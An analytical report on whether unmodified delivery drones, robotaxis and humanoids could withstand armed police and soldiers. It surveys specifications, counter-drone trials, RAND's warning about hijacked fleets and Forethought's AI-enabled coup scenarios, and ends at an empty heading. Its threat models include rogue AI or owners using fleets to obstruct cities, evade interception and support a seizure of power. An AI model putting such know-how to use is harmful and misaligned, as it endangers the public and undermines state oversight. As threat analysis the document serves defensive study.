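# Could unmodified delivery drones, robotaxis and humanoid robots withstand armed police and soldiers?

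## The claim that civilian robots are no match for police and soldiers

Delivery drones now lower parcels into gardens, robotaxis carry passengers across cities, and a few companies have begun to put humanoid robots to work. One company may own thousands of these machines, and it can usually send instructions and new software to all of them at once. Some researchers therefore worry about what a hostile owner, or an intruder who had taken control from the owner, could do with them. Sceptics reply that delivery robots and taxis would be no match for people with guns.

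A "civilian fleet" means many robots, drones or driverless vehicles that one company runs for commercial work. "Security forces" means both police and military, though the difference between them often matters. Police officers work among the public under ordinary law and mostly carry light weapons. Soldiers have far heavier weapons and, in most democracies, need a special legal basis to act at home.

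### The machines

A delivery drone takes off from a depot, flies itself to an address, lowers or drops its parcel and flies home. Amazon plans to offer this in nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, six times its earlier reach, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge*. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expects to fly from more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027, within reach of over 40 million people. These are company plans, and the number of people within range is a poor guide to how many aircraft are flying. The aircraft are small, and the heaviest of the main American models weighs 78 pounds.

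A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. An onboard computer drives it using cameras, radar and laser scanners, and remote staff help when the computer cannot handle a situation. Waymo, another Alphabet company, runs robotaxis in several American cities. For this report's question, the most important fact about a robotaxi is that it has the size and weight of an ordinary car.

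Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape, walk or roll, and pick things up with their hands. They are much less common in public than drones or robotaxis. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, calls the market nascent and notes that many of its leaders are Chinese. Humanoids may become more common if costs fall. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its life, and that mass production could push this below $1.

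RAND also added up market figures for mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, and found that the total far exceeds the civilian and military workforce of the US federal government. The comparison is loose, because the figures are worldwide projections and the machines belong to many owners, so no single company could command anything like that number.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the sceptical argument goes like this:

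1. The machines carry little. Payload is the weight a machine can carry beyond its own, and for a delivery drone it is a few pounds.
2. They have no armour, so a bullet or a heavy vehicle is enough to stop one.
3. They run down quickly. Endurance, meaning how long a machine can work before it must recharge or change batteries, is short.
4. Their links can fail. A command link is the radio, mobile-network or cable connection through which people or servers direct a machine. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it.
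5. Their routes are predictable, because they leave from known depots and keep to mapped streets or flight paths.

From this the sceptic concludes that a civilian fleet gives its owner no force that could face the state's.

Each premise points to a way of defeating a machine. Defeating a machine means stopping it from doing its task by destroying, disabling, blocking, seizing or grounding it. Security forces also have tools for this, including counter-drone systems, which detect drones or bring them down by radio, gunfire, net, laser or another drone. Armies also have their own robots, including uncrewed ground vehicles, which are wheeled, tracked or legged military robots that a soldier usually steers from a distance.

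Jamming cuts a machine's connection, but what the machine does next depends on its onboard autonomy and its lost-link behaviour. Onboard autonomy is its ability to carry on using only its own sensors and computers. Lost-link behaviour is the response its makers have programmed for a failed connection, such as returning, landing or pulling over. A jammed drone that lands is out of action, but a jammed car that stops in the middle of a junction is still an obstacle.

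Published versions of this claim mostly concern private armies. A commentary on mercenaries from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that private military firms could topple hostile governments in only a few cases, because most such regimes are "too big, strong, and entrenched". Overthrowing a foreign government is about the most demanding task a private force could be given, so this conclusion has little bearing on whether a robotaxi company could shut down a city centre for an afternoon.

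A more closely related argument appeared on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *The benevolence of the butcher*, a post about who would hold power once machines did all the work. One commenter argued that American defence contractors could in theory already supply a paramilitary force and overthrow the government, but that this is nowhere near feasible in practice. The commenter guessed that the federal government would step in if Elon Musk began building thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes. Another participant objected that "An AI army doesn't snitch", whereas the present safeguard relies on plotters having to recruit many people in secret.

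Neither side of that exchange discusses the robots' weaknesses. The commenter is confident because they expect the state to notice in time and be willing to act. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could assemble a private tank force, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone could assemble a civilian fleet, because a company can openly buy thousands of delivery drones, with permits, and people will assume they are for deliveries.

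### From one machine to a fleet

The five premises concern a single machine in an open confrontation with an officer who has already decided to stop it, but the conclusion covers whole fleets and any sort of contest between their owner and the state. The conclusion follows only if many weak machines are still weak together and the contest would be a fight. Either assumption might be true in a given case, but the premises do not establish either one.

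A large fleet might be effective against police or soldiers even if each machine would lose an individual encounter. It could achieve saturation, which means presenting more targets at once than the defenders can deal with. It could also come out ahead on cost exchange, which means the defenders spend more to stop each machine than the machine cost. Both outcomes depend on how quickly and cheaply the defenders can stop the machines.

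The contest may also be over something other than who wins a fight. An owner could want a fleet for any of five tasks, and the premises weigh very differently on each:

- Winning a fight means hurting or overpowering armed people. All five premises apply, and the sceptic is on the firmest ground.
- Holding a place means staying there while others try to take it back. Armour and endurance count for most. Payload matters less, unless the machines have to bring supplies.
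- Obstructing movement means blocking a road, a gate or a runway. A robotaxi needs no payload for this because its own bulk does the work, and a flat battery may make it harder to shift.
- Observing takes little more than the cameras that many of these machines already carry. Jamming can stop the pictures from reaching the owner, though a machine that gets home may still have a recording.
- Using up the defender's time works with almost any machine that an officer has to check, chase or tow. Here the machine can be defeated and still have done its job.

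The sceptic may be right that civilian robots would lose a fight with police and soldiers, but this would show little about whether the robots could cause obstruction or delay. Similarly, evidence that robotaxis can jam a city does not show that their owner could govern anyone or defy the state for long.

### What "unmodified" means

People often mean different things by "unmodified" robots. In the strictest sense, both the hardware and the software are as the company deployed them, so the owner can give only the orders that the ordinary system accepts, such as a delivery address or a pick-up point. This doesn't rule out sending a great many machines to the same place. In a looser sense, the hardware is the same but the owner has replaced the software. The owner can then choose the machine's routes, how cautious it is around pedestrians and what it does when it loses its communications link,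 within limits that depend on the machine.

The claim does not cover armed or armoured machines. They are a useful comparison, especially in wars, but an attack by a drone with a bomb attached is evidence about the bomb at least as much as about the drone. The same is true of an ordinary van full of explosives, because the explosives do the damage even though the van is unmodified.

New software could weaken some of these premises but not others. It cannot change a robot's payload, armour or battery size, though better route planning might stretch the battery a bit. Predictable routes come largely from software, so an update could change them. The weakness of the command link is only partly fixable, because new software might let a machine do more on its own but cannot give it a better radio or a faster computer. A sceptic can therefore rely on all five premises if the claim is about robots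 exactly as deployed, but can rely fully on only three if it is about the hardware alone.

### The RAND warning

Vermeer, Bonds and their two co-authors wrote about the looser sense, warning that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An attacker with such a system might find a flaw that many robots share, take them all over at once, and have them carry out instructions intelligently without step-by-step control. The researchers reasoned from scenarios and ran no tests, and they noted that experts did not agree on when AGI would arrive.

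Their threat table lists what three kinds of attacker might do at four levels of harm, which are intimidation, violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. An individual might stalk a victim or extort money, commit scattered assaults, or cause one mass-casualty event, but the table lists no catastrophic damage by individuals. Organised groups could do anything from threatening their rivals to causing several mass-casualty events. Hostile states could stalk leaders and their families, carry out a continuing campaign of violence, mount an insurgency of humans, AI and robots, or wage general warfare.

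The table does not separate what a robot could do as sold from what it could do only with something added, but readers can do so using the scenarios in the text.

| Scenario from Vermeer and colleagues | What it needs beyond the machine | Nearest task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled cars jam traffic | Nothing | Obstructing |
| Vehicles block highways and emergency services, and locomotives block a railway | Nothing | Obstructing |
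| Drones follow people from home or work | Nothing to intimidate; a weapon to kill | Observing |
| Cars collide on command, or carry off a passenger | Nothing | Harming people who are not fighting back |
| Humanoids threaten or attack people at home or in public | Nothing | Harming people who are not fighting back |
| Large drones crash into crowds or vulnerable sites | Nothing, though explosives would make it deadlier | Harming people or property |
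| Large hijacked vehicles attack crowds or fuel sites | Explosives | Harming people or property |
| A coordinated attack destroys fuel storage around a major port | Explosives | Harming people or property |

The largest disaster in the RAND paper, the attack on a port, depends on explosives, although unmodified vehicles contribute by keeping the emergency services away. No unmodified robot beats an armed officer in any of these scenarios. The paper therefore does little to undermine the sceptic's claim that civilian robots would lose a fight with police or soldiers. Its challenge to the sceptic concerns obstruction, surveillance and surprise attacks on unarmed people.

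Vermeer and colleagues had in mind a hijacker, a hostile state or a rogue AI rather than a hostile owner, and they designed many of their remedies to keep outsiders out. They suggested that robots accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers, and take software updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. These measures do very little against a hostile owner, who is the authorised controller and runs the charging stations.

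Some of their other proposals would work against an owner. They suggested that robots carry receivers for two signals, one that keeps them away from sensitive places and one that makes them shut down safely. If the state held the transmitters, and the owner could not secretly switch off the receivers, police could stop a fleet without touching the robots. They also favoured building robots with no more ability than their job requires, which would limit the harm a robot could do under its owner's orders as well as a hacker's. They reasoned that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

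### Why Forethought looks to military robots

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar see the main danger in military AI rather than civilian robots. Their April 2025 report for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines how one person or a small group could seize a country using AI much more capable than any that existed at the time. It describes four routes that use military AI. Armed robots might be built to obey a single leader, secretly made loyal to their developer, or hacked, or the plotters might quickly build a new force in secret. The first three routes require the state to have already put autonomous weapons into its own forces.

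Forethought agrees with the sceptics about present-day private armies. It wrote that building serious military force takes many people and a long time, and that the authorities would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national military. It expected advanced AI to weaken this safeguard by doing the design and manufacturing without human workers.

Civilian robots do appear in one of their fictional scenarios. A company builds up a huge industrial base of factories and general-purpose robots, and when the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which then attack officials. The general-purpose robots work in the factories, and the purpose-built weapons do the fighting. Even so, they argued in an appendix that general-purpose robots should have the same sort of safeguards as military ones if someone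 could quickly repurpose them into a force able to support a coup.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Davidson was particularly cautious about whether a company could secretly take control of a military's robots and drones. He did not expect one general AI model to get direct control of all of them. He said a military would use hundreds of specialised systems, and the company would have to get past people whose job includes looking for foreign sabotage. "The military isn't stupid," he said, and he thought the task might be impossible. His argument is about subverting the army's machines, which a company would not need to do if it used a fleet it already owned.

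The same body of work also suggests that a challenger need not match the state's strength. The Forethought report cites coups that 60 troops carried out in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Davidson explained such cases with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups, in which the plotters win by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. These cases are less relevant to a robot company, because the soldiers belonged to the army they were trying to sway and could at least believably claim its backing. It is hard to see why a garrison would conclude from a fleet of robotaxis that the company had already won.

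A government can also target the company instead of its robots. In early 2026 the US government, in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, designated it a "supply chain risk". According to *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, rigorous enforcement could cut Anthropic off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google and perhaps put it out of business. Such pressure would work just as well on a company whose robots had thick armour and week-long batteries. But it is slow, and it might not deter an owner who only wanted to block a city for a day.

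## What the specifications show about payload, armour and endurance

If pressure on the company came too late, police or soldiers would have to deal with the machines themselves. The sceptic's first three premises, on payload, armour and endurance, imply that this would be easy. Those premises can be checked against published figures, some of which are more reliable than others.

Most of the drone figures come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews the likely effects on people and wildlife before a company starts delivering in a new area. These reviews are mostly about noise, but they also list each aircraft's weight, payload and speed, using numbers supplied by the companies. Wing itself prepared one review for Atlanta, the FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026), under the agency's supervision.

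The table's robotaxi is the Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat car that now carries passengers in Austin and Dallas (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Its weight comes from Tesla's filing with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which Electrek (2026) published. The humanoid figures are weaker evidence because they are the makers' own claims from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions may do better.

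| Machine | Weight fully loaded | Payload | Payload as share of loaded weight | Speed | Range or working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon MK30 | 83.2 lb | 5 lb | 6% | 67 mph | 15-mile round trip, 13 minutes |
| Wing 7000W-B | 14 lb | 2.3 lb | 16% | 59 mph | 12-mile round trip, 12 minutes |
| Wing 8000-A | 24.3 lb | 5 to 6.6 lb | 20 to 27% | 59 mph | 12-mile round trip, 12 minutes |
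| Zipline P2 | 63 lb | 8 lb | 13% | 47 mph | 20-mile round trip, 26 minutes |
| Tesla Cybercab | 3,730 lb | 617 lb | 17% | that of a car | about 290 miles |
| Unitree G1 humanoid (maker's claims) | 81 lb | 4.4 lb per arm | 5% | 4.5 mph | about 2 hours |
| 1X NEO humanoid (maker's claims) | 121 lb | 55 lb | 45% | walking pace | about 4 hours |

The drones' times are for a round trip to the edge of the service area at cruising speed, before any hovering.

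### What the drones carry, and what they weigh

Amazon uses a 78 lb aircraft to carry a 5 lb parcel. The Wing 8000-A carries far more for its size, but the FAA has published two payload figures for it. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (July 2026), a nationwide review of drone delivery, listed 6.6 lb, or 27% of the loaded weight. Its Atlanta review a month later gave 5 lb, or about 20%. Wing's own announcement, Woodworth's *Customer demand and Wing’s Aircraft Library design approach shape new aircraft*, also gave a payload of up to 5 lb, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the aircraft carries day to day.

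The DroneUp PRISM V2 has the largest payload of any aircraft on the FAA's July list, at 10 lb. A large fleet could move a lot in total, but only in loads of 10 lb or less, so it could not deliver barriers or heavy equipment.

The payload figure leaves out the mass of the aircraft, which matters in a collision. A loaded MK30 weighs 37.7 kg and cruises at about 30 metres per second, so its kinetic energy is ½ × 37.7 × 30², or about 17 kilojoules (kJ). A Cybercab moving at 11 mph has about the same. The parcel accounts for only 6% of the MK30's energy, so an empty MK30 is almost as dangerous to be hit by as a full one. The other drones have much less energy: about 6 kJ for the Zipline P2, 4 kJ for the larger Wing aircraft and 2 kJ for the smaller one.

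This is why Vermeer and colleagues could count drones crashing into crowds among the harms that need no added weapon. The energy is only an upper limit on the damage, because a light airframe crumples or glances off. Each drone can also crash this way only once. The operators' systems plan the routes, and the MK30 can detect and avoid obstacles, so an owner would probably have to replace the standard software to crash an aircraft deliberately. Zipline's drone also has a parachute, which opened over two Texas towns in the summer of 2026 and nobody was hurt, according to DroneXL's *Four delivery drones, one table* (2026).

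### Time in the air

Amazon plans to deliver up to 7.5 miles from each of its Texas bases, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026). Its longest round trip is therefore 15 miles and takes about 13 minutes. Wing's longest is 12 miles and takes about the same time. Zipline may deliver up to ten miles from each of its Dallas-area sites under the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025), so its longest round trip is 20 miles, which takes 26 minutes at its slower speed of 47 mph.

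Hovering adds little time to a flight but uses a lot of energy. In forward flight the wings support these aircraft and the motors only have to overcome drag, but in a hover the rotors must hold up the full weight. A Wing drone hovers for about 30 seconds at its base while it takes on the parcel, and for another 30 at the customer's address. Zipline's drone hovers for about 75 seconds at 330 feet while it lowers a small delivery pod on a line, according to the FAA's *Reevaluation of the 2022 Final Environmental Assessment*.

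Wing's drones have so little spare energy that it limits where they can deliver. In Atlanta, some will collect parcels from shops away from their base and may deliver only within one mile of those shops, "due to flight energy constraints". Part of the reason must be that the drone has already used energy getting to the shop, and the pickup itself can take up to 90 seconds.

These times are all shorter than the full battery life, because an aircraft needs a reserve for wind or a diversion. DroneXL lists a dock-to-dock range of 24 miles for the Zipline P2, which would take about 31 minutes to fly. In its national review, the FAA put typical round trips at 10 to 40 minutes for drones that fly on rotors alone and named the battery as the main limit on distance. It expected some longer-range aircraft to fly 60 miles one way.

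A Wing drone's twelve minutes of flight are enough to deliver a parcel but not to watch a place for long. Flying to and from a point two miles away would take about four minutes, leaving about eight for circling. An owner who wanted to keep one camera over a street all afternoon would need a series of drones taking turns.

Wing plans to keep up to 24 delivery drones at each of as many as 43 Atlanta bases, and to make at most 400 deliveries a day from each base between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. If every delivery went to the edge of the delivery area and took 13 minutes, including hovering, a base making 400 deliveries a day would have about six of its 24 drones in the air on average. Across all 43 bases, about 250 of a little over 1,000 drones would be in the air.

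These are maximum numbers for a delivery business that spreads its flights through the day, and Wing expects to start well below them. If a base launched all 24 aircraft at once, they would all land within about 15 minutes and have to charge before the next wave. The endurance premise is clearly right about any single delivery drone. How far it limits a network can't be worked out from any aircraft's specifications, because it depends on charging times and on how many aircraft the defenders bring down.

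### Why the machines have no armour

Each drone has a maximum takeoff weight, so every pound of armour means a pound less cargo. A rifle-resistant plate of the kind soldiers wear over the chest typically weighs 5 to 8 lb and covers less than one square foot. A single plate would use up the MK30's whole 5 lb payload and leave nearly all of the aircraft exposed, and the smaller Wing drone could not lift one.

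Engineers could instead build a heavier drone and keep the cargo, but it would have less range. A winged aircraft's energy use per mile is roughly proportional to its weight, so a 10% heavier one flies about 9% less far on the same battery. Power use rises faster in a hover, with weight to the power of 1.5, so 10% more weight requires about 15% more power. A bigger battery and stronger motors would recover some of the range but add more weight. Delivery companies have no commercial reason to accept the extra weight and shorter range, and Amazon builds the MK30 from ordinary aircraft materials, which the FAA lists as steel, aluminium and composites such as plastic.

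Rotors could not go behind armour, because they need open air around them. The MK30 has six, the Zipline P2 five, the larger Wing aircraft twelve and the smaller one sixteen. A drone with many rotors might survive losing one, but DroneXL found no statement in the filings of how many motors any of the four can lose. Amazon says that no single failure would make the MK30 uncontrollable, and it fits a backup flight controller, but gunfire or a net may damage several parts at once. The lithium-ion battery can also catch fire if something pierces it.

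A robotaxi has the same problem with its sensors, which need a clear view. Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, has 13 cameras and four lidars (laser scanners), down from 29 cameras and five lidars in the previous generation of equipment, according to EV Magazine's *Meet the Ojai*. Waymo cut the number to save money. An encyclopedia article, *Waymo Ojai*, lists ten wipers that keep the sensors clean, which suggests that even dirt can interfere with them. These figures don't show how many sensors the car can lose before it stops, or whether it would stop somewhere harmless.

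Tyres are also a weakness, and police forces already have tools for attacking them. An empty Cybercab has 617 lb of payload to spare, so it could carry some armour, although it would then no longer be unmodified. Protecting a passenger vehicle against rifle fire usually adds about a ton, well beyond that allowance.

The specifications therefore support the armour premise only to the extent that none of the machines in the table has armour. They do not show how quickly an officer could stop one. For example, a drone that loses a rotor might still fly home or might crash, and only tests can show which.

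### What a robotaxi has instead

The other two premises fit robotaxis badly. The Cybercab can carry about the same fraction of its weight as the smaller Wing drone, but for the car that means two adults with luggage, and for the drone a couple of pounds. The 617 lb in the table is the difference between the car's empty weight of 3,113 lb and its legal maximum of 3,730 lb. *Tesla Cybercab specs revealed in EPA filing* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the same two weights in kilograms, 1,412 and 1,692.

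The car's own weight matters more for blocking a road. Dragging a car with locked wheels across dry asphalt takes a force of roughly 70% of its weight, so an empty Cybercab would need a pull of about 2,200 lb. That would take a crowd of strong people, though a tow truck could do it easily if it could reach the car. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so an officer who got inside could not simply drive it to the kerb. An officer can pick up the smaller Wing drone with one hand, and two people can carry an MK30.

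The Cybercab's weight also makes it dangerous when it moves. At 30 mph an empty one has about 127 kJ of kinetic energy, more than seven times as much as a cruising MK30. Any car of the same weight has the same energy at that speed, and police have long experience of stopping cars with human drivers. Nothing in the specifications suggests that a driverless car would survive a collision better.

The Cybercab's EPA filing lists a range of 418 miles in laboratory tests, but the car would manage less on the road. *Tesla Cybercab's full specs are now out* (Vlad, 2026) notes that the EPA usually multiplies such results by about 0.7 to allow for real conditions, which gives about 292 miles.

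The battery holds about 48 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so the car uses about 0.16 kWh per mile, or 2.4 kilowatts at a city average of 15 mph. If the driving computer, sensors and air conditioning draw another 2 kilowatts between them, which is a guess and not a Tesla figure, a full battery would last about 11 hours of slow driving, or about a day parked with everything switched on.

Waymo opened its Ojai van to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). According to ArenaEV's *Waymo launches first purpose-built robotaxi*, the van has a 93 kWh battery, nearly twice as large as the Cybercab's. Waymo has published no official range, and the van is bulkier than the Cybercab, so it may not drive any further. If we again guess that its systems draw 2 kilowatts, it could stand with them running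 for nearly two days.

Robotaxis rarely start the day with a full battery, and the police could close the charging stations. Both would shorten a robotaxi's running time, but it would still be far longer than a drone's quarter of an hour. Of the first three premises, only the lack of armour describes a robotaxi well.

### Humanoids

Humanoids are closer to what the sceptic describes, although there is less evidence about them. Companies do not have to file weights and ranges for humanoids as they do for delivery drones, and a sales page may list a load without saying how long the robot can hold it.

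The G1, a humanoid robot sold by the Chinese company Unitree, is about as tall as a nine-year-old child and weighs about 77 lb. Unitree claims that each arm can hold about 2 kg (4.4 lb) and that the battery lasts about two hours. At its top walking speed of 2 metres per second, the G1 has about 70 joules of kinetic energy, and a jogging adult has several times as much.

The Norwegian-American company 1X makes stronger claims for NEO, a household robot that it put on sale in October 2025 for $20,000. NEO weighs 66 lb, and 1X says it can carry 55 lb and lift 154 lb. If this is right, NEO can carry a greater share of its weight than anything else in the table, and the payload premise does not hold for it. But 1X built NEO to be safe around families, with tendons that pull the joints gently and a soft body under a knitted suit, and the padding and suit would give little protection against weapons.

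A humanoid's battery life depends heavily on what it is doing. Figure AI, another American company, said in 2025 that its newest battery held 2.3 kWh and gave about five hours of work, which implies an average draw of 460 watts. Running takes far more power. At a half marathon for humanoids in Beijing in April 2025, the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took two hours and 40 minutes and its team changed the battery three times, so each battery lasted about 40 minutes. Humanoids have become much faster since, but a contest with police would be closer to the race than to light work such as folding laundry. The headline figures of two to five hours are probably too high for any humanoid that has to hurry, climb or push.

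Tiangong Ultra also fell once during the race, and most of the 21 robots that started did not finish. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay standing, so it collapses if its power fails, while a car stays upright. A person can also knock over a G1, which has less than half the mass of an average man. Unitree has released videos in which people kick the G1 and it either keeps its balance or gets up again. The company chose the footage, so the videos show that the robot can recover but not how often it does.

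Hands also limit humanoids. Makers often publish how much an arm can hold but seldom how hard the fingers can squeeze. Grip strength decides whether a robot can keep hold of something a person is trying to pull away. An average man can grip with around 100 lb of force. Small motors or tendons drive robot fingers, and makers mostly advertise the fingers' delicacy. Published speeds normally apply to flat, firm floors, and few makers give a speed for rubble, wet grass or a crowded staircase.

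On these figures, the armour and endurance premises fit humanoids well, and the payload premise fits the G1 but perhaps not NEO. Unlike the drones and cars, however, even a weak humanoid can open a door, climb some stairs and pick up a tool that somebody has left there, all without any change to its hardware. This blurs the line between an unmodified robot and an armed one. Payload is a poor guide to this ability because what the robot picks up can matter more than how heavy the object is.

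## What tests of counter-drone and vehicle-stopping tools show

How easily someone can stop an unarmoured machine depends on their tools and skill. Armed forces have tested many counter-drone tools since small drones began killing soldiers in large numbers in Ukraine, but mostly on small quadcopters over military land. The results need some adjusting to apply to an 83 lb Amazon drone above a street.

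### Gunfire

A rifle bullet can wreck a drone, but the shooter has to aim ahead of a small moving target and hit it with one projectile. Paul Schwennesen, an analyst who has travelled to Ukraine nine times, called this "next to impossible" (Siebert, 2026, *Fort Leavenworth SAMS students get hands-on counter-drone shotgun demo*). A shotgun fires a cloud of pellets, so a shot that is slightly off can still hit.

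Shotgun pellets slow down quickly, which limits their range. Charles Burgess, a major on the US Air Force's shooting team, puts that range at 50 to 100 metres in *Golden Dome's Innermost Layer* (Burgess, 2026), an article for the Air Force's Air University. Reaching 100 metres requires dense, hard pellets such as tungsten. *Tungsten shotgun shells beat lead against drones in trials* (Allison, 2026) reports that tungsten also worked better than lead against small drones in British Army trials, but the minister who told Parliament about the trials gave no hit rates.

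At cruising speed, an MK30 flying straight at a shooter would cover the last 100 metres in a little over three seconds. Wing's drones would take nearly four seconds and Zipline's nearly five. DroneXL (2026) estimated that the fast attack drones soldiers train against could cover the same distance in about two seconds.

Several manufacturers now sell rifle cartridges that split into pellets, so soldiers don't have to carry a second weapon to shoot at drones. DroneXL gave an effective range of about 165 feet for one version and 330 feet for another. In April 2026, soldiers in North Carolina shot down several small quadcopters with the longer-range version, according to *Soldiers with the XVIII Airborne Corps are training with anti-drone rounds* (Slayton, 2026).

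The best published result for gunfire comes from a similar design, the Drone Killer Cartridge. NSWC Crane (2026), the US Navy laboratory that invented it, announced a 92% success rate in a demonstration at Camp Atterbury, a military base in Indiana. The announcement did not include the number of drones, their speed or their distance, and it was unclear whether the 92% referred to shots or drones.

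Testing more drones gives a much more precise estimate of the success rate. If 11 out of 12 drones fell, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99%, but if 92 out of 100 fell, the range would narrow to between 85% and 96%.

The demonstration also can't show how much the special cartridge helped without a test of ordinary ammunition on the same targets. The US Army has started making this kind of comparison. In November 2026, *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported that soldiers had tested a shotgun as a control group for newer counter-drone technology.

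Other Army tests have used faster targets or harder conditions, but the Army has published less about how they went. *Learning Lessons from Ukraine* (Strout, 2026) describes a May 2026 test near Fort Bragg in which soldiers compared types of ammunition against drones flying at over 40 mph. The shooters included members of the Army Marksmanship Unit, who are among the best shots in the country. Even these drones may have been slower than a cruising delivery drone.

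In April, engineers tested software that aims a gun mounted on a moving vehicle. The gun destroyed drones, and the team planned later tests at higher speeds (Barth, 2026, *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*). Neither account includes a hit rate.

A delivery drone should be easier to hit than the quadcopters in these tests because it is larger and, with its standard software, usually flies a straight course. But it has more rotors and weighs much more, so a few pellets that would bring down a small quadcopter might not bring down an MK30.

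A falling MK30 would endanger anyone underneath. A loaded one dropping 60 metres would gain up to 22 kJ, more than its kinetic energy at cruising speed. The US Government Accountability Office's *Counter-Drone Technologies* lists the risk of falling drones as a drawback of bullets and lasers.

### Nets and interceptor drones

A net stops a drone by tangling its rotors. *Vision-Based Cooperative MAV-Capturing-MAV* (2025) describes outdoor trials in which three large quadcopters chased a smaller one using their own cameras and fired a net once it had been within reach for half a second. They caught it in 11 of 17 attempts (65%). The target flew in a steady circle at 4 metres per second (about 9 mph), without evasive manoeuvres. Zipline's delivery drone cruises about five times as fast, and Amazon's more than seven times as fast.

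Evasion can matter even more than speed. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) simulated three net-carrying drones with ten seconds to catch one equally agile drone, running each pairing of strategies 10,000 times. Pursuers using a steering rule adapted from guided missiles caught 55% of targets that simply moved away from them, but only 2.9% of targets that had learned to evade through trial and error. These pursuers mostly failed by crashing or leaving the arena. Pursuers trained in a similar way to the evading targets caught 88% of both kinds of target.

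The simulation favored the pursuers in some ways, because it gave them the target's exact position and the arena had no buildings or trees. But delivery drones would probably be easier to catch than the simulated targets, because an aircraft that flies on wings and carries a parcel can't turn like a racing quadcopter. The simulation mainly shows that a catch rate measured against a drone on a fixed path may fall sharply if the owner replaces the software.

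Interceptor drones chase the target and ram it, net it or explode beside it. They can reach much further than a shotgun, but a crew has to find the target first. Several European companies demonstrated interceptors to NATO officials at a Latvian test range in May 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone journey*). One company's interceptor hit its target, missed and then hit again. Another's first attempt left the target unharmed, but a later one worked.

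The test range was a cleared square of grass and sand, two kilometres on each side, and even there light rain reduced visibility. One successful interceptor had a warhead that scatters metal fragments, which could injure people below if it were set off above a shopping street.

The US Army has looked for a counter-drone tool better suited to cities. Soldiers in the Washington area have trained with the Bumblebee, an interceptor that can destroy a drone in the air or follow it back to its launch point to find the operator (Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Expands NCR Counter-UAS Layered Defense with Bumblebee Training*). Following a drone would probably be of little use against a delivery company, because its depots are not secret and police could go to them directly.

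### Lasers, microwaves and jammers

A laser heats one spot on a drone until something melts or burns, so the beam has to stay on the target for a while. The shooter doesn't have to aim ahead of the drone, because light arrives almost instantly. Buildings block the beam, and fog or heavy rain weakens it. Lasers can reach much further than shotguns, so a beam that misses can endanger aircraft.

The best-known recent test examined this danger. In February 2026, the use of a counter-drone laser led to a temporary halt in flights at El Paso airport in Texas. Soon afterwards, a military laser brought down a drone near Fort Hancock, also in Texas, which turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection (AVweb's *FAA, Pentagon Clear Border Anti-Drone Lasers*).

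The military and the FAA then tested the laser in New Mexico in March. They measured what it did to aircraft materials, checked that it shut off automatically, and collected data on the risk to pilots' eyes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401, FAA Complete Counter-Drone Laser Tests at White Sands*. The FAA concluded that the lasers did not increase the risk to the flying public. This finding helps with permission to use lasers near airports, but it doesn't measure how often they stop drones.

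The laser maker AeroVironment (2026) reported that its team had "safely engaged over a thousand drone targets" in more than 66 test events over four years. This much larger figure could be misread in the same way, because an engagement is not necessarily a kill and the company was making a point about safety.

High-power microwave weapons send out a pulse that upsets or burns out a drone's electronics. Epirus (2025), which makes one called Leonidas, reported that the weapon disabled all 61 drones at a demonstration in August 2025, 49 of them with a single pulse. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), whose reporter was the only journalist there, described waves of drones falling at Camp Atterbury.

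The result is impressive, even though the maker ran the event. But the 49 drones that fell together are closer to one trial than to 49, because whatever made the pulse work on one probably made it work on the rest. In a city, a pulse's effect on the many other electronics also matters as much as its effect on the drones.

Jamming is older and cheaper, but it works only if the drone needs the link being jammed. US forces can rarely test it properly at home because it also interferes with aircraft navigation and mobile phones. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026), two of the military's best-known recent counter-drone exercises left out jamming. The US military ran 67 counter-drone tests between September and December 2025, but Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said the data did not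 allow informed comparisons between systems tested in different places.

One exercise, at an airfield in Florida in September 2025, came closer to real conditions. Special forces attacked with drones that included jam-resistant models. Some were connected by fibre-optic cable, and operators in Colorado flew others over the mobile network. Ross said the exercise helped set the task force's priorities. He later relied on performance data from Ukraine rather than the department's own tests.

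### From a test range to a city

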